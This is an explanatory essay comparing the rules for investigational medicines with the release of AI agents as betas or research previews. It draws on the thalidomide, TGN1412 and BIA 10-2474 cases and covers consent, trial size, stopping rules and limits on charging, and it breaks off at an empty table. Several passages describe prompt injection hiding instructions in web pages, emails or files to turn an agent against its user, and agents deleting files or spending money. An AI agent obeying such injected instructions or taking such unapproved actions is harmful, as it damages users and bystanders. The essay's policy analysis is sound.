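# What the rules for unproven medicines can teach about releasing immature AI agents

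## Unproven medicines and unfinished AI agents: the background

Every new medicine goes through a period in which people take it before anyone has shown that it is safe or that it works. Governments allow this under certain conditions. In the United States, people must normally agree to take part, only a limited number may do so, researchers must record what happens to them, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can stop the research. AI companies now release some products at a comparable stage. They offer AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing, buying or running code, under labels like "beta" or "research preview", and they set most of the conditions themselves. Whether medicine's conditions would make sense for these products depends on details of both fields, beginning with what "unproven" means in law.

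### Approved and investigational medicines

An approved medicine is one that a regulator has cleared for sale for a stated use, after reviewing evidence from tests in people. An investigational product is a drug or device that doctors may use in people only to study it, because no regulator has approved it for sale. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, a guide for companies, explains that federal law bars a company from shipping a drug across state lines without an approved marketing application. A company that wants to send an unapproved drug to researchers in several states must therefore get an exemption by filing an investigational new drug application, or IND. The law thus prohibits shipping unapproved drugs by default and makes an exception for study, whereas companies may release most software unless a law forbids it.

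The exception is narrow. Under the binding US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application*, a company may not promote an investigational drug as safe or effective for the use under study, distribute it commercially, or "test market" it. The company may charge trial participants for the drug only with the FDA's written permission, and only to recover the direct costs of supplying it.

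Whether a drug is investigational depends on how it is being used, so the same drug can be ordinary treatment for one patient and experimental for another. Regulators and drug companies agree common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), and its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025) counts an approved medicine as an investigational product when researchers test it for an unapproved purpose.

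Medicine allows drugs to be used before they are proven because some of the proof can come only from people. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research, states that medical progress rests on research that must eventually include participants, according to a comparison of the 2013 and 2024 texts by DGHO, the German society for haematology and medical oncology. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reports that more than 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals are never approved, mostly because of safety or effectiveness problems that show up only in human trials. The FDA wrote that document to promote alternatives to animal tests, so it had a reason to stress their failures. But the figure is consistent with *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of drug-testing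 methods, which reports that regulators eventually approve about 10% of drugs that enter human trials. Some of the rest fail for commercial reasons, but a ban on all use before proof would still prevent researchers from gathering most of the proof.

### Who answers for a study, and four kinds of safeguard

Each study of an investigational product has a sponsor, the company or person legally responsible for it. A sponsor can hire contractors to do nearly all of the work, but under the ICH guideline it keeps overall responsibility for what they do. An ethics committee independent of the study team must also approve each study before anyone enrols. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board. ICH recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside the medical sciences, and allows only members independent of both the sponsor and the researchers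 to vote. The FDA (2025) adopted the ICH text as US guidance, which does not bind companies the way federal regulations do.

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study after learning its purpose, risks and alternatives. It lets people decide for themselves whether to take a risk, but it doesn't make the drug safer. ICH therefore treats consent as a process of explanation and discussion, with the signed form as the record. The ethics committee reads the explanatory material beforehand and checks any payment to participants, because a large enough sum could pressure them to take part.

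Limits on who is exposed come mainly from the trial phases, the usual order of human drug studies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation* gives the typical numbers: 20 to 80 people in phase 1, which looks at side effects as the dose rises; no more than several hundred in phase 2, which tests whether the drug works against a particular disease; and several hundred to several thousand in phase 3, which begins only after preliminary evidence that the drug works. If a drug harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it, and cases are independent, the chance that *n* people all escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. A study of 80 people with no cases of a serious harm therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a true rate of nearly 4%. With 3,000 people, the figure drops to 0.1%. Small studies can detect common harms while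 exposing few people, but detecting rare harms requires many more people to take the drug.

Monitoring starts with recording adverse events, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reporting* defines as any harm that occurs during use of a product, "whether or not considered drug related." The definition is deliberately broad because when one participant has a heart attack, nobody may be able to tell whether the drug caused it. The answer may emerge only when researchers compare the number of heart attacks among people who took the drug with the number among people who did not, and leaving out doubtful cases would bias the comparison. The duty to report to the FDA is narrower. If there is evidence that the drug caused a serious and unexpected harm, the sponsor must report it within 15 days of establishing that the case qualifies, or within 7 days of first hearing of it if the harm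 was fatal or life-threatening. Some trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who see the results as they accumulate and can advise the sponsor to stop.

Several parties can stop a study. Before it begins, the sponsor can set a stopping rule, which specifies a result that will halt the study or its next step. An ethics committee can withdraw its approval. The FDA can order a clinical hold, which delays or suspends the study. Under a hold, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, researchers may not enrol anyone new and are expected to take existing participants off the drug unless the agency decides that stopping would be worse for them. The study may restart only when the FDA notifies the sponsor that it may. If the agency terminates the IND, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the sponsor to end every study under it and to recall or otherwise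 dispose of the unused drug.

### What an AI agent can do, and what the release labels mean

A chatbot's user has some chance to notice a wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent may have already acted on its mistake by the time the user sees it. An agent connected to an email account can send and delete messages in the user's name. It can overwrite files in a folder it has access to, and it may be able to spend money if it uses a browser where the user is logged in to a shop or a bank. Attackers can also turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads (a prompt injection). The agent may also harm people who neither use the product nor agreed to the risk, such as a colleague whose documents are in a shared folder.

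Two products from the autumn of 2026 show how far this has gone. In October the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Duet, an agent app for professionals and small businesses. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* (2026), it runs in the background, monitors the apps they connect, completes tasks, and requests approval for high-risk actions. Medicine lacks a safeguard like this approval step, because a drug cannot ask before it acts. The step's value depends on which actions the software classes as high-risk and on whether a busy person reads the request. In November the search company Perplexity launched Teammates. As Sugue (2026) described in *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*, users assign these agents a continuing role, such as watching bug reports or researching a market, and the agents then plan the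 work, carry it out and return the result for review.

Both products are research previews. Companies use that label, like "beta", for products they release before they consider them finished. General availability means release to all eligible customers as a finished product. Neither "beta" nor "research preview" has a legal definition in AI, so neither label by itself obliges a company to study anything, report what goes wrong, or stop.

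Companies often combine the labels with limits on access, which tend to follow the price of a subscription. Claude Duet went to paying subscribers through a waiting list, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. Perplexity restricted Teammates to individual subscribers on its Max plan and left out those on Pro. On December 4, McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google was extending auto browse, an agent in its Chrome browser, from its two most expensive AI plans to a cheaper one, in the United States and India only. Price tiers hold down the number of users and waiting lists let a company add them gradually, but neither selects people for their ability to spot or survive an agent's mistake, and neither makes further expansion depend on a finding about safety. Early access is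 also one of the things subscribers pay for, which is nearly the reverse of the arrangement in medicine, where a sponsor may not sell an investigational product at a profit.

AI companies have a serious argument for releasing agents early, and it resembles the one made in medicine. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, a philosophical study of real-world tests of language models, Mollen (2025) argues that laboratory tests leave gaps that only use can fill. Benchmarks, the standardised tests of AI performance, may cover only the abilities their designers already know about, and a good score may not predict how well a system will work among real people and institutions. The argument seems even stronger for agents than for the chatbots Mollen mostly discusses, since agents use websites and accounts that their makers did not build.

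The argument shows that some exposure is needed, but not how much or who should bear it. Mollen thinks the ethical safeguards are weak: people may not know they are part of a test, researchers may be unable to identify those they have harmed, and companies often run studies without the review required of most scientific research. Whether every preview counts as research is debatable. A company might reply that it is simply selling an early version to willing buyers, though that is harder to defend when the product's label includes the word "research".

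### The stage before approval

Most public debate about applying medicine's rules to AI concerns approval for sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term approval regulation for a regime in which a regulator requires tests and can forbid later steps, such as sale, based on the results. Proposals to treat AI this way usually focus on the moment of release. For instance, *Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) recommends an approval gate that the most capable general-purpose models would have to pass before reaching the market. The rules for investigational products apply earlier, when people are using the product and evidence about it is still being gathered. The question here is which of those earlier rules could be adapted to AI agents in beta or research preview, and where the comparison fails. One could favour consent forms and stopping rules for agents while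 opposing an approval gate for AI.

The two stages are not fully separable, though. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator's power to dictate how companies test depends heavily on its power to refuse approval afterwards. A sponsor follows the testing rules partly because it will need the FDA to accept the results, for this drug and the next one. A company that can decide on its own to move an agent from preview to general availability has no such reason to comply, so a rule copied from the investigational stage would have to be enforced some other way, such as through a statute, a contract or liability for harm.

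Carpenter and Ezell also complain that comparisons between the FDA and AI have mostly relied on "vague metaphors". To fix this, they list the conditions that let drug regulation work. Among other things, there is an identifiable product to regulate, outsiders can see that a test is taking place, and researchers have a good idea of what can go wrong and how to measure it. Liver damage is a standard example, because so many drugs pass through the liver. Carpenter and Ezell had the most advanced AI models in mind, and some of their doubts apply less to agents. The company behind Claude Duet, for example, is easy to identify. But it is harder to say exactly what the product is from one month to the next, because the company can change the underlying model without changing the name.

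A good analogy between a medical rule and a similar-looking AI practice must identify why the rule worked in medicine and show that the same reason holds for AI agents. A drug trial with eighty people can reveal something about the next three thousand because the drug stays the same, human bodies are broadly similar, and one participant's bad reaction does not cause another's. The 3/*n* calculation depends on that independence. The calculation can fail badly for agents, because a single malicious instruction on a popular website might reach thousands of users in an afternoon, and attackers may not bother to write it until there are thousands of users to reach. An uneventful trial with a few hundred people would then be weak evidence about the risk at full scale. Starting small would still limit how many people the early mistakes could hurt, and this separate reason for doing it applies to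 agents as well as drugs.

Consent raises a similar difficulty. In most drug trials, the person who signs the consent form also bears the main risk, but an agent's user cannot consent for the people who receive its emails.

The power to stop may transfer better than either. Nobody can recall a drug that someone has already swallowed, but a company that runs an agent on its own servers can switch it off for everyone or roll it back to an earlier version. Repairing an agent takes longer than withdrawing it. Mollen notes that developers cannot redesign a language model in response to a single bad outcome, as they might redesign a toaster. A rollback also doesn't undo actions the agent has completed, such as payments that have cleared.

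## Thalidomide in the United States: an unapproved drug handed out as a trial

The American rules for investigational drugs took their modern form after a company used a supposed trial to prepare the market for a sedative. Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in the late 1950s, and doctors in many countries later recommended it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell (Merrell) applied to the FDA to sell it under the name Kevadon. The FDA never approved the application, but up to 20,000 Americans received the drug.

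### A trial with few records

At the time, a company could start giving people a new drug without first showing the FDA any evidence that it was safe. Merrell sent doctors more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets as "investigational" stock, according to HeinOnline's *The Thalidomide Tragedy* (2026). Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported in the summer of 1962 that 1,231 doctors had received the drug, compared with earlier estimates of about 100. Some of the 20,000 patients who were given thalidomide were in a smaller trial by another company, Smith, Kline & French, according to The New York Times' *The Story of Thalidomide in the U.S., Told Through Documents* (2020). Nobody knows how many tablets patients took, but if all of Merrell's had gone to 20,000 people, each would have had about 125, enough for four months at one a night.

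Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, later wrote in autobiographical reflections that the FDA published that thirty or forty of the doctors were genuine investigators, whose findings Merrell submitted. She wrote that Merrell told the others, more than a thousand, that approval was close and that they didn't need to keep careful records. In 1962 the FDA obtained Merrell's instructions to its salesmen, and Kelsey concluded from them that the visits were meant to make doctors familiar with the product. In a memo that The New York Times obtained, another FDA official found that Merrell had helped researchers write their scientific articles, "almost to the extent of ghost writing for them".

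Twenty thousand people is several times the size of a normal phase 3 programme. By the 3/*n* rule, researchers who followed that many patients could expect to detect a harm that struck only one in 6,700. Thalidomide's effect on the fetus was far more common. HeinOnline cites an estimate that the risk of birth defects was probably above 50% when a woman took the drug early in pregnancy. At a 50% risk, the chance that five such pregnancies would all end without a defect is about 3%. Merrell learned almost nothing from distributing the drug to thousands of patients, although a doctor who followed five of these women to delivery would very probably have seen the harm.

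When Kelsey asked about pregnancy, Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, replied that so many people used thalidomide that any problem would already have come to light. German doctors were already seeing more babies with severely shortened limbs, but had not yet connected the defect with the drug.

Kelsey also described how confusion about American use misled H. Weicker, a German researcher who was close to finding the cause of the deformities. Weicker wrote to medical centres in the United States to ask whether they had seen a similar increase. Only one had, in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city. But Weicker believed that thalidomide was on general sale in America, an impression that Grünenthal's letters had encouraged, so the lack of cases elsewhere seemed to show that the drug was not the cause. Counts of harm are hard to interpret without knowing how many people used the product, and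 where.

### Why Kelsey refused

By law, a drug application was approved automatically unless the FDA objected within sixty days. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the thalidomide file because she was new and they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. She and two colleagues found problems in every part of it. The chemist, who read German, noticed mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist questioned how much of the drug animals had absorbed, since a drug the body barely absorbs can look harmless even at enormous doses. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. Merrell resubmitted, and the FDA again found the application incomplete.

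Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed peripheral neuritis, painful and sometimes permanent nerve damage, after months on thalidomide. According to HeinOnline, British packages had carried a warning about it since August 1960, but Merrell had not included the warning in its application. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, up to nine months of it might harm a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug's use only in late pregnancy. The company was unwilling to run a longer study and offered to put a warning on the label instead.

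Kelsey wrote that her objections were largely theoretical and rested on the absence of evidence that the drug was safe. She did not foresee missing arms and legs, but the FDA could keep the drug off the market without anyone predicting that harm, because Merrell had to supply the evidence of safety. The refusal did not affect the tablets that doctors already had, though, and Kelsey did not know about most of them.

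### Why the recall took so long

Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in West Germany in late November 1961, and Merrell told Kelsey on November 30. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that in the following days Merrell wrote only to the 37 American doctors it had named in its application, about 3% of those who had the drug. Kelsey recalled that the FDA assumed these were all the doctors involved. It began to suspect otherwise in March 1962, when Merrell withdrew its application and mentioned a later letter to everyone who had received the drug. The FDA asked for the full list of doctors on April 11 and received it two weeks later. On July 20 it heard that the recall was complete.

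By then the *Washington Post* had put the story on its front page. Within days, the FDA ordered its inspectors to interview every doctor on the list, eight months after the drug was withdrawn in Germany. The New York Times found that some of the doctors were on holiday for weeks, while others denied having given out the drug or refused to talk. Tablets had also reached people who had not been prescribed them. One doctor prescribed thalidomide to a man who gave it to his daughter, and the FDA concluded that it had harmed her child. But the agency dropped the inquiry because the case did not help it build a prosecution of Merrell.

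Sources still disagree about how many children were harmed. Kelsey's account for the FDA attributes ten cases to tablets released for American trials and at least seven to tablets that families obtained abroad, although elsewhere it puts the overseas share of the seventeen at about half. The magazine Harvard Public Health argues that the true number of children maimed was almost surely in the dozens, with scores of miscarriages and stillbirths as well. Kelsey doubted that the FDA had found every case, and pointed out that a woman might have lost a pregnancy before she knew she was pregnant. Without proper records, even the number of pregnant women who took the drug is uncertain. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* gives a figure of at least 207, while Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* puts it in the thousands.

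In July 1963 the FDA asked the Department of Justice to prosecute Merrell on 24 counts, including marketing an unapproved drug and claiming it was safe. The department declined in September 1964. Its letter put the number of American babies malformed by Kevadon at one, and somebody wrote "Not correct" in the margin.

### What Congress and the FDA changed

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to pass a bill reforming the drug laws. After the thalidomide story broke, Congress passed it unanimously as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, and the FDA issued regulations for investigational drugs in 1963. Kelsey and Tantibanchachai describe how the amendments and regulations together dealt with most of what had gone wrong.

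| Failure in the thalidomide case | Response in 1962–63 |
|---|---|
| The FDA did not know which doctors had the drug | Companies must describe a trial to the FDA before it starts, and submit the names of investigators as they add them |
| Merrell told doctors not to bother with records | Investigators must agree to keep records and to tell the company about adverse effects |
| News of side effects reached the FDA late | Companies must report alarming side effects immediately and send a progress report every year |
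| Many patients did not know the drug was experimental | Doctors must obtain the patient's consent |
| Testimonials made up much of the evidence | Companies must prove that a drug works, as well as that it is safe |
| A missed deadline meant automatic approval | Sale requires a positive decision by the FDA |

Opponents said the new law would slow drug development and raise drug prices. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. But this comparison cannot separate the effect of the testing rules from that of the new requirement to prove effectiveness, and some of the missing drugs may not have worked.

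The FDA also had to enforce the new rules. Kelsey became head of the branch that reviewed the new filings, which had twelve or thirteen physicians and started with two or three hundred filings. A few years later, companies distributed another drug, dimethyl sulfoxide, widely and with inadequate control, and the FDA again learned only afterwards who had received it. Its staff also caught investigators falsifying records. In 1967 the agency set up a separate unit to visit investigators and check their work.

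### The present rules, from filing to leftover stock

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug today must first file an investigational new drug application (IND). The Code of Federal Regulations requires the application to contain a plan for the coming year, with an estimate of how many patients will receive the drug, and a protocol for each study that sets out who may take part, the dose, and how doctors will watch for harm. The company must also describe how it makes the drug and summarise the animal tests, including any effects on reproduction and the developing fetus. It must report what is already known from use in people and list any country where the drug has come off the market for safety reasons.

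Under these rules, Merrell would have had to disclose the British cases of nerve damage, but animal tests might still have missed the birth defects. According to HeinOnline, one rat study produced a single malformed offspring at 1,200 times the usual dose, and malformations in rabbits required 90 to 120 times the comparable human dose.

The sponsor then waits thirty days. Unless the FDA orders a clinical hold in that time, the IND takes effect automatically. As in 1960, the FDA can still give permission simply by not objecting, but that permission now covers a particular study with a stated number of patients rather than sale to the whole country.

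A trial's protocol limits how many people it can enrol. The usual sizes of the three phases, from a few dozen people to several thousand, are not legal limits. To enrol significantly more people than planned, a sponsor must first submit the change to the FDA and get the ethics committee's approval.

The rules on drug accounting seem to respond to Merrell's conduct. A sponsor may ship the drug only to investigators in the study, and must record the recipient's name and the date, quantity and batch of each shipment. Investigators may give the drug only to participants under their own supervision or that of a colleague who answers to them. They must record how much each participant used, keep a case history for each one, and return any unused drug. The sponsor and investigators must keep their records for at least two years after the drug's approval or the end of the research. If the sponsor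 concludes that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the studies concerned within five working days and notify every investigator who has ever taken part in them.

Each package must also carry the words "Caution: New Drug—Limited by Federal law to investigational use". The label may not describe the drug as safe or effective for the purpose under study. A pharmacist or relative who finds the package can see from the label that any use outside a study is illegal. By contrast, the word "beta" on an AI agent doesn't limit what anyone may do with it.

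### The ban on promotion

The rule against promoting an investigational drug applies to the sponsor, the investigators and anyone acting for them. It restricts commercial promotion, but companies may still publish scientific findings, even in the popular press. If a sponsor promotes the drug commercially, the FDA may move to terminate the IND. Eye on FDA, a blog about the agency, reviewed past FDA citations and found that promotion of investigational products had not been a common violation. Companies may be obeying the rule, or the FDA may seldom look for breaches.

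The same rule also forbids a sponsor to "unduly prolong" an investigation once it seems to have enough data to apply for approval. Without this clause, a company allowed to charge for a drug under study might keep studying it and never apply. AI companies face no such limit and can leave a product in beta for as long as they like. The beta label may even help them by lowering customers' expectations.

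If the medical rule on promotion applied to AI agents, preview agents would break most of it. Anthropic and Perplexity announced Claude Duet and Teammates publicly and offered them to subscribers as useful tools. Under such a rule, both companies could have published their test results but could not have advertised the agents as effective.

I would not apply the whole rule on claims to agents, because part of the reason for it doesn't apply to them. Patients usually cannot tell whether a drug works, since many would have recovered without it, so advertising can easily mislead them. But someone who asks an agent to book a train can often see whether it booked the right one. Safety is harder for users to judge. A user whose agent has worked well for a month has learned little about what it will do when it encounters a prompt injection, much as a woman who slept well on thalidomide had no sign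 of what it was doing to the fetus. The case for restricting claims about an agent during a preview is therefore stronger for safety than for usefulness.

### The limits on charging

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a sponsor may charge trial participants for an investigational drug only if it satisfies the FDA that the drug is extraordinarily expensive to supply and that it could not run the trial without charging for this reason. It must also provide evidence that the drug could have a significant advantage over available products, and show that the trial's data are essential for approval or for an important change to the drug's labelling. The sponsor may then recover direct costs such as raw materials and shipping, but not research spending or the cost of a factory meant mainly for later commercial production. An independent accountant must approve the calculation.

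The rules on charging are slightly looser for expanded access, in which patients receive an investigational drug as treatment outside a trial. For larger groups of patients, the sponsor may add the cost of monitoring and administration to the price, but it must show that the trials needed for approval are still enrolling enough people. Permission to charge normally lasts a year at a time. For medical devices, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of promotion and other practices* allows the price to cover research and development too.

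Price caps like these might change little for AI agents. The company pays for the computing power an agent uses on every task, so a large part of a subscription could qualify as direct cost. Under the device rule, the company could add its research spending. Companies also tend to bundle preview agents with finished products in one monthly plan, so the accountant would have to decide how much of the fee was for the preview.

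Banning companies from charging for preview agents could backfire, because subscription prices are one of the few things that limit how many people use them. If companies had to give these agents away, many more people might use them. Giving a drug away free doesn't enlarge a drug trial, because the protocol fixes the number of participants. A ban on charging for AI agents would need a similar limit on the number of users.

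The conditions for permission to charge would matter more than the cap on the price. To get that permission, a drug company must explain what the trial is meant to establish and why the data are essential, while an AI company can sell a preview without saying what it hopes to learn.

### How far the parallel holds

In both Merrell's distribution of thalidomide and a public beta of an AI agent, the company decides how many people receive the product, largely for commercial reasons, and describes the release as a test. But Merrell told most of its doctors not to bother with records, whereas AI companies can collect data on how people use their agents and correct faults as they find them. Whether a beta is marketing presented as testing depends on what the company does with the results. One sign of a real test is that the company can say in advance which finding would delay general release.

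The missing register of harm more closely resembles the situation with AI agents. A company may keep a careful list of its agent's failures and show it to nobody. Outsiders who hear of ten deleted mailboxes then can't tell whether they came from a thousand users or a million, roughly as Weicker couldn't. Any company whose product has millions of users can also argue, as Murray did, that a serious problem would have surfaced by now. The strength of that argument depends on how well the company can detect such problems.

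Users of a preview agent know that it is unfinished if they read the label, while many thalidomide patients did not know that their tablets were experimental. The technical differences are larger. Merrell could not say where its tablets were, whereas a company that runs an agent on its own servers can log which accounts used a faulty version and what the agent did for them, and can roll the agent back without finding the users. The company loses this advantage if it publishes the underlying model for download, because copies on other people's computers are as hard to recall as tablets in people's homes.

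Logs also have gaps. A log may show that an agent deleted a folder but not that the user wanted to keep it. It may also omit people harmed indirectly, like the daughter who got thalidomide from her father. The company also holds the logs. In December 1961 the FDA believed that 37 letters had reached every doctor with thalidomide, because Merrell had supplied only those doctors' names. The agency may now inspect and copy a sponsor's records of any study under an IND, so it no longer has to rely on the sponsor's list.

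## Two drug trials that went wrong: exposing a few people first and knowing when to stop

The American rules that followed thalidomide required companies to describe a trial in advance and keep track of who received the drug. Two European trials under comparable rules still put twelve healthy volunteers in hospital, and one of them died. Regulators and ethics committees had approved both trials, but the researchers exposed people to the drugs too quickly, and the trial plans included too little guidance on what to do when somebody fell ill.

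### TGN1412: six men in an hour

TGN1412 was an antibody that attaches to CD28, a molecule on most T cells, which direct much of the immune response. Its developer, the German company TeGenero, expected it to stimulate mainly the T cells that restrain the immune system. On 13 March 2006 the contractor Parexel gave it to people for the first time, in a private unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Of the eight healthy men who took part, six received the drug and two received a saline placebo.

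Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the men afterwards, reported in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006) that the infusions began at 8 a.m., ten minutes apart. Headaches started 50 to 90 minutes after a man's infusion, and within 90 minutes all six who had received the drug were having a violent immune reaction called a "cytokine storm", in which the body floods itself with inflammatory signals. By that night their lungs and kidneys were failing. All six survived, two of them after long periods of intensive organ support.

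When the sixth man received the drug at nine o'clock, the first had had a headache for at most ten minutes, if he had one yet. Waiting two hours after the first infusion would very probably have spared the other five men.

The short interval between doses had passed two reviews. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes how an immunologist, writing on TeGenero's notepaper, told the ethics committee that a cytokine reaction was possible but the risk was low. The committee asked about the volunteers' pay and tuberculosis screening, but neither it nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the plan to dose eight men within two hours. According to the volunteers' information sheet, staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons", so the gaps were apparently not a safety measure.

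The starting dose looked cautious. Sims set out the arithmetic in slides on the EU medicines regulator's website. The highest dose that had caused no observed harm in animals was 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, equivalent to about 16 mg/kg in a person. The usual practice is to divide that human dose by at least ten for safety. TeGenero divided it by 160 to get 0.1 mg/kg.

But a safety factor helps only if the animals respond to the drug roughly as people do, and in the TGN1412 tests they did not. Another method starts from the smallest dose expected to have any effect in people. Sims estimated that about 0.001 mg/kg of TGN1412, a hundredth of what the men received, would occupy a tenth of the drug's targets. Bonate, Rogge and colleagues (2025), in *Sentinel Dosing*, a statement for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, note that the actual dose nearly saturated the target.

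British investigators found no fault in how the drug had been made or given, and called the reaction unpredictable. Most experts disagree that it was unpredictable, according to Bonate and colleagues. The dispute matters more for choosing the dose than for spacing out the volunteers, because a longer gap between volunteers would have limited the damage whether or not anyone had foreseen the reaction.

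The health secretary appointed an expert panel, led by the immunologist Gordon Duff, which made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). The panel's interim advice for new and potentially riskier drugs was to give the first dose to only one person, then wait long enough for a reaction to develop (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*).

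### BIA 10-2474: the sixth dose

Ten years later the Portuguese company BIAL was developing BIA 10-2474, an oral drug that blocks an enzyme so that one of the body's own cannabis-like substances builds up. The contractor Biotrial tested it in Rennes. According to d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), *Enquete sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation*, the official inquiry for the French health minister, eight groups took single doses rising from 0.25 mg to 100 mg in the first part of the trial. In a later part, new groups took the drug daily for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 50 mg. Each of these groups had eight people, two of them on placebo. The first group of the trial was the only one in which two volunteers were dosed a day before the rest.

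Nobody had a recorded serious reaction until the 50 mg group. BIAL justified that dose by pointing out that 10 mg taken daily built up in the body by a factor of about 1.7. At that rate, 50 mg a day would be comparable to a single dose of 85 mg, and volunteers had already tolerated 100 mg. This reasoning holds only if the body clears large doses as efficiently as small ones. Experts advising the French drug regulator suspected that this stopped being true at around 40 mg. BIAL disagreed, and d'Autume and Duhamel could not settle the question. Blood results from the 20 mg group might have helped, but they were not ready when BIAL and Biotrial chose the next dose.

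The inquiry also criticised the size of the last dose increase. Earlier daily doses had doubled each time, but the last was two and a half times the one before. D'Autume and Duhamel would have expected the steps to shrink as the doses grew. The increase had little obvious purpose, since less than 10 mg probably blocked the enzyme completely.

On Sunday 10 January 2016, the fifth day at 50 mg, one volunteer felt unwell. Doctors saw him several times during the day, and his early symptoms seemed minor and passed. At about 6:30 p.m. other volunteers alerted staff, and the duty doctor found alarming signs. The sick volunteer reached the hospital at 9:28 p.m. From 8 a.m. the next day, Biotrial's staff gave the seven others their sixth dose. At about 9 a.m., a Biotrial doctor called the hospital to ask how the first man was.

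He had deteriorated in the early hours, and he died within days. BIAL and Biotrial suspended dosing that afternoon. Four other volunteers later developed serious neurological problems, and the last of the six men on the drug went into hospital for observation. Nobody can say how much the Monday dose contributed, since these men had already taken five doses. But Biotrial had accepted on Sunday night that the drug might be responsible, and its staff would have learned that the patient was getting worse if they had phoned the hospital before eight o'clock.

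D'Autume and Duhamel counted this as the first of three major failings. Biotrial also didn't tell the other volunteers what had happened or ask whether they still wanted to continue, and the two companies didn't inform the regulator until Thursday. Yet the inquiry concluded that the trial's protocol had not broken any rules.

The protocol's stopping conditions were weak. They halted the next increase in dose if at least four people in a group had the same kind of "severe" reaction, meaning one that kept them from their normal activities. The protocol gave no instruction for "serious" reactions, which are worse because they kill, threaten life, cause lasting disability or put someone in hospital. It also did not specify when to stop dosing within a group. Other conditions, such as abnormal laboratory results, required six affected people, which was everyone on the drug. On the Monday morning,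 the volunteers' only protection was that staff were free to stop sooner.

### The rules that followed

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early* (2017) revised advice the agency first issued after the TGN1412 trial. It covers the pace of a trial as well as the dose.

In every group, one person should normally receive the drug before the others, a practice called sentinel dosing. If the trial uses a placebo, one person should normally receive it at the same time. The researchers then wait, for a period that depends on how the drug behaves in the body, and review the results before dosing the rest of the group. They must also review each group's results before starting the next. A sponsor can lengthen that pause within limits set in the protocol, but needs a formal amendment to shorten it.

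A healthy volunteer's first dose should normally be lower than the dose expected to have a noticeable pharmacological effect. Depending on how uncertain the evidence is, the agency lets the sponsor calculate the first dose from that level, from the dose expected to have the smallest effect, or from the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. The protocol must also cap the volunteers' total exposure to the drug.

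The stopping rules are much stricter than those used in Rennes. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing should stop at once if the drug may have caused a serious reaction in one participant, or severe reactions in two participants in the same group. The protocol must specify whether the stop is temporary or final, and the sponsor should tell participants about a serious reaction before their next dose. Under these rules, the decision to stop dosing in Rennes would have been made by half past nine on Sunday night.

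The two trials support different rules. In London, where the reaction took about an hour, dosing one sentinel first would have protected the other five men. In Rennes the harm appeared on the fifth day of dosing, so a sentinel one day ahead would have given at most a day's warning. A written stopping rule would have prevented the Monday doses in Rennes, but in London all six men had received the drug before any of them reacted.

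### What a group of three or six can show

Cancer researchers have long used a stopping rule called the "3+3" design. Three people receive a dose. If none suffers serious harm, the next three receive a higher one. If one does, three more people receive the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three is seriously harmed. If two people at the same dose are seriously harmed, the researchers stop raising the dose.

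Suppose the true chance of serious harm at some dose is *p*, and one person's reaction does not affect another's. The chance that the researchers go on to a higher dose is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³

The first term is the chance that none of the first three people is harmed. The second is the chance that exactly one of them is harmed, multiplied by the chance that none of the next three is. If the true rate of harm is 10%, the sum is 0.729 + 0.243 × 0.729, or about 91%. At 30% it is about 49%, and at 50% about 17%.

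So a dose that seriously harms three people in ten passes the test about half the time. Researchers can still catch the mistake at the next dose. If that dose harms half of those who take it, the chance that both doses pass is only about 8%, but catching the mistake there means harming people at the higher dose. Patients with advanced cancer may accept that risk for a drug that could help them. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to look for the highest tolerable dose in healthy volunteers, who have nothing to gain medically.

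The table uses the same arithmetic to compare the other rules, showing the chance that a dose passes when six people take the drug. The agency's limits are one serious reaction or two severe ones. The Rennes protocol allowed up to three severe reactions.

| True rate of the harm being counted | 3+3 | Stop at 1 in 6 | Stop at 2 in 6 | Stop at 4 in 6 (Rennes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
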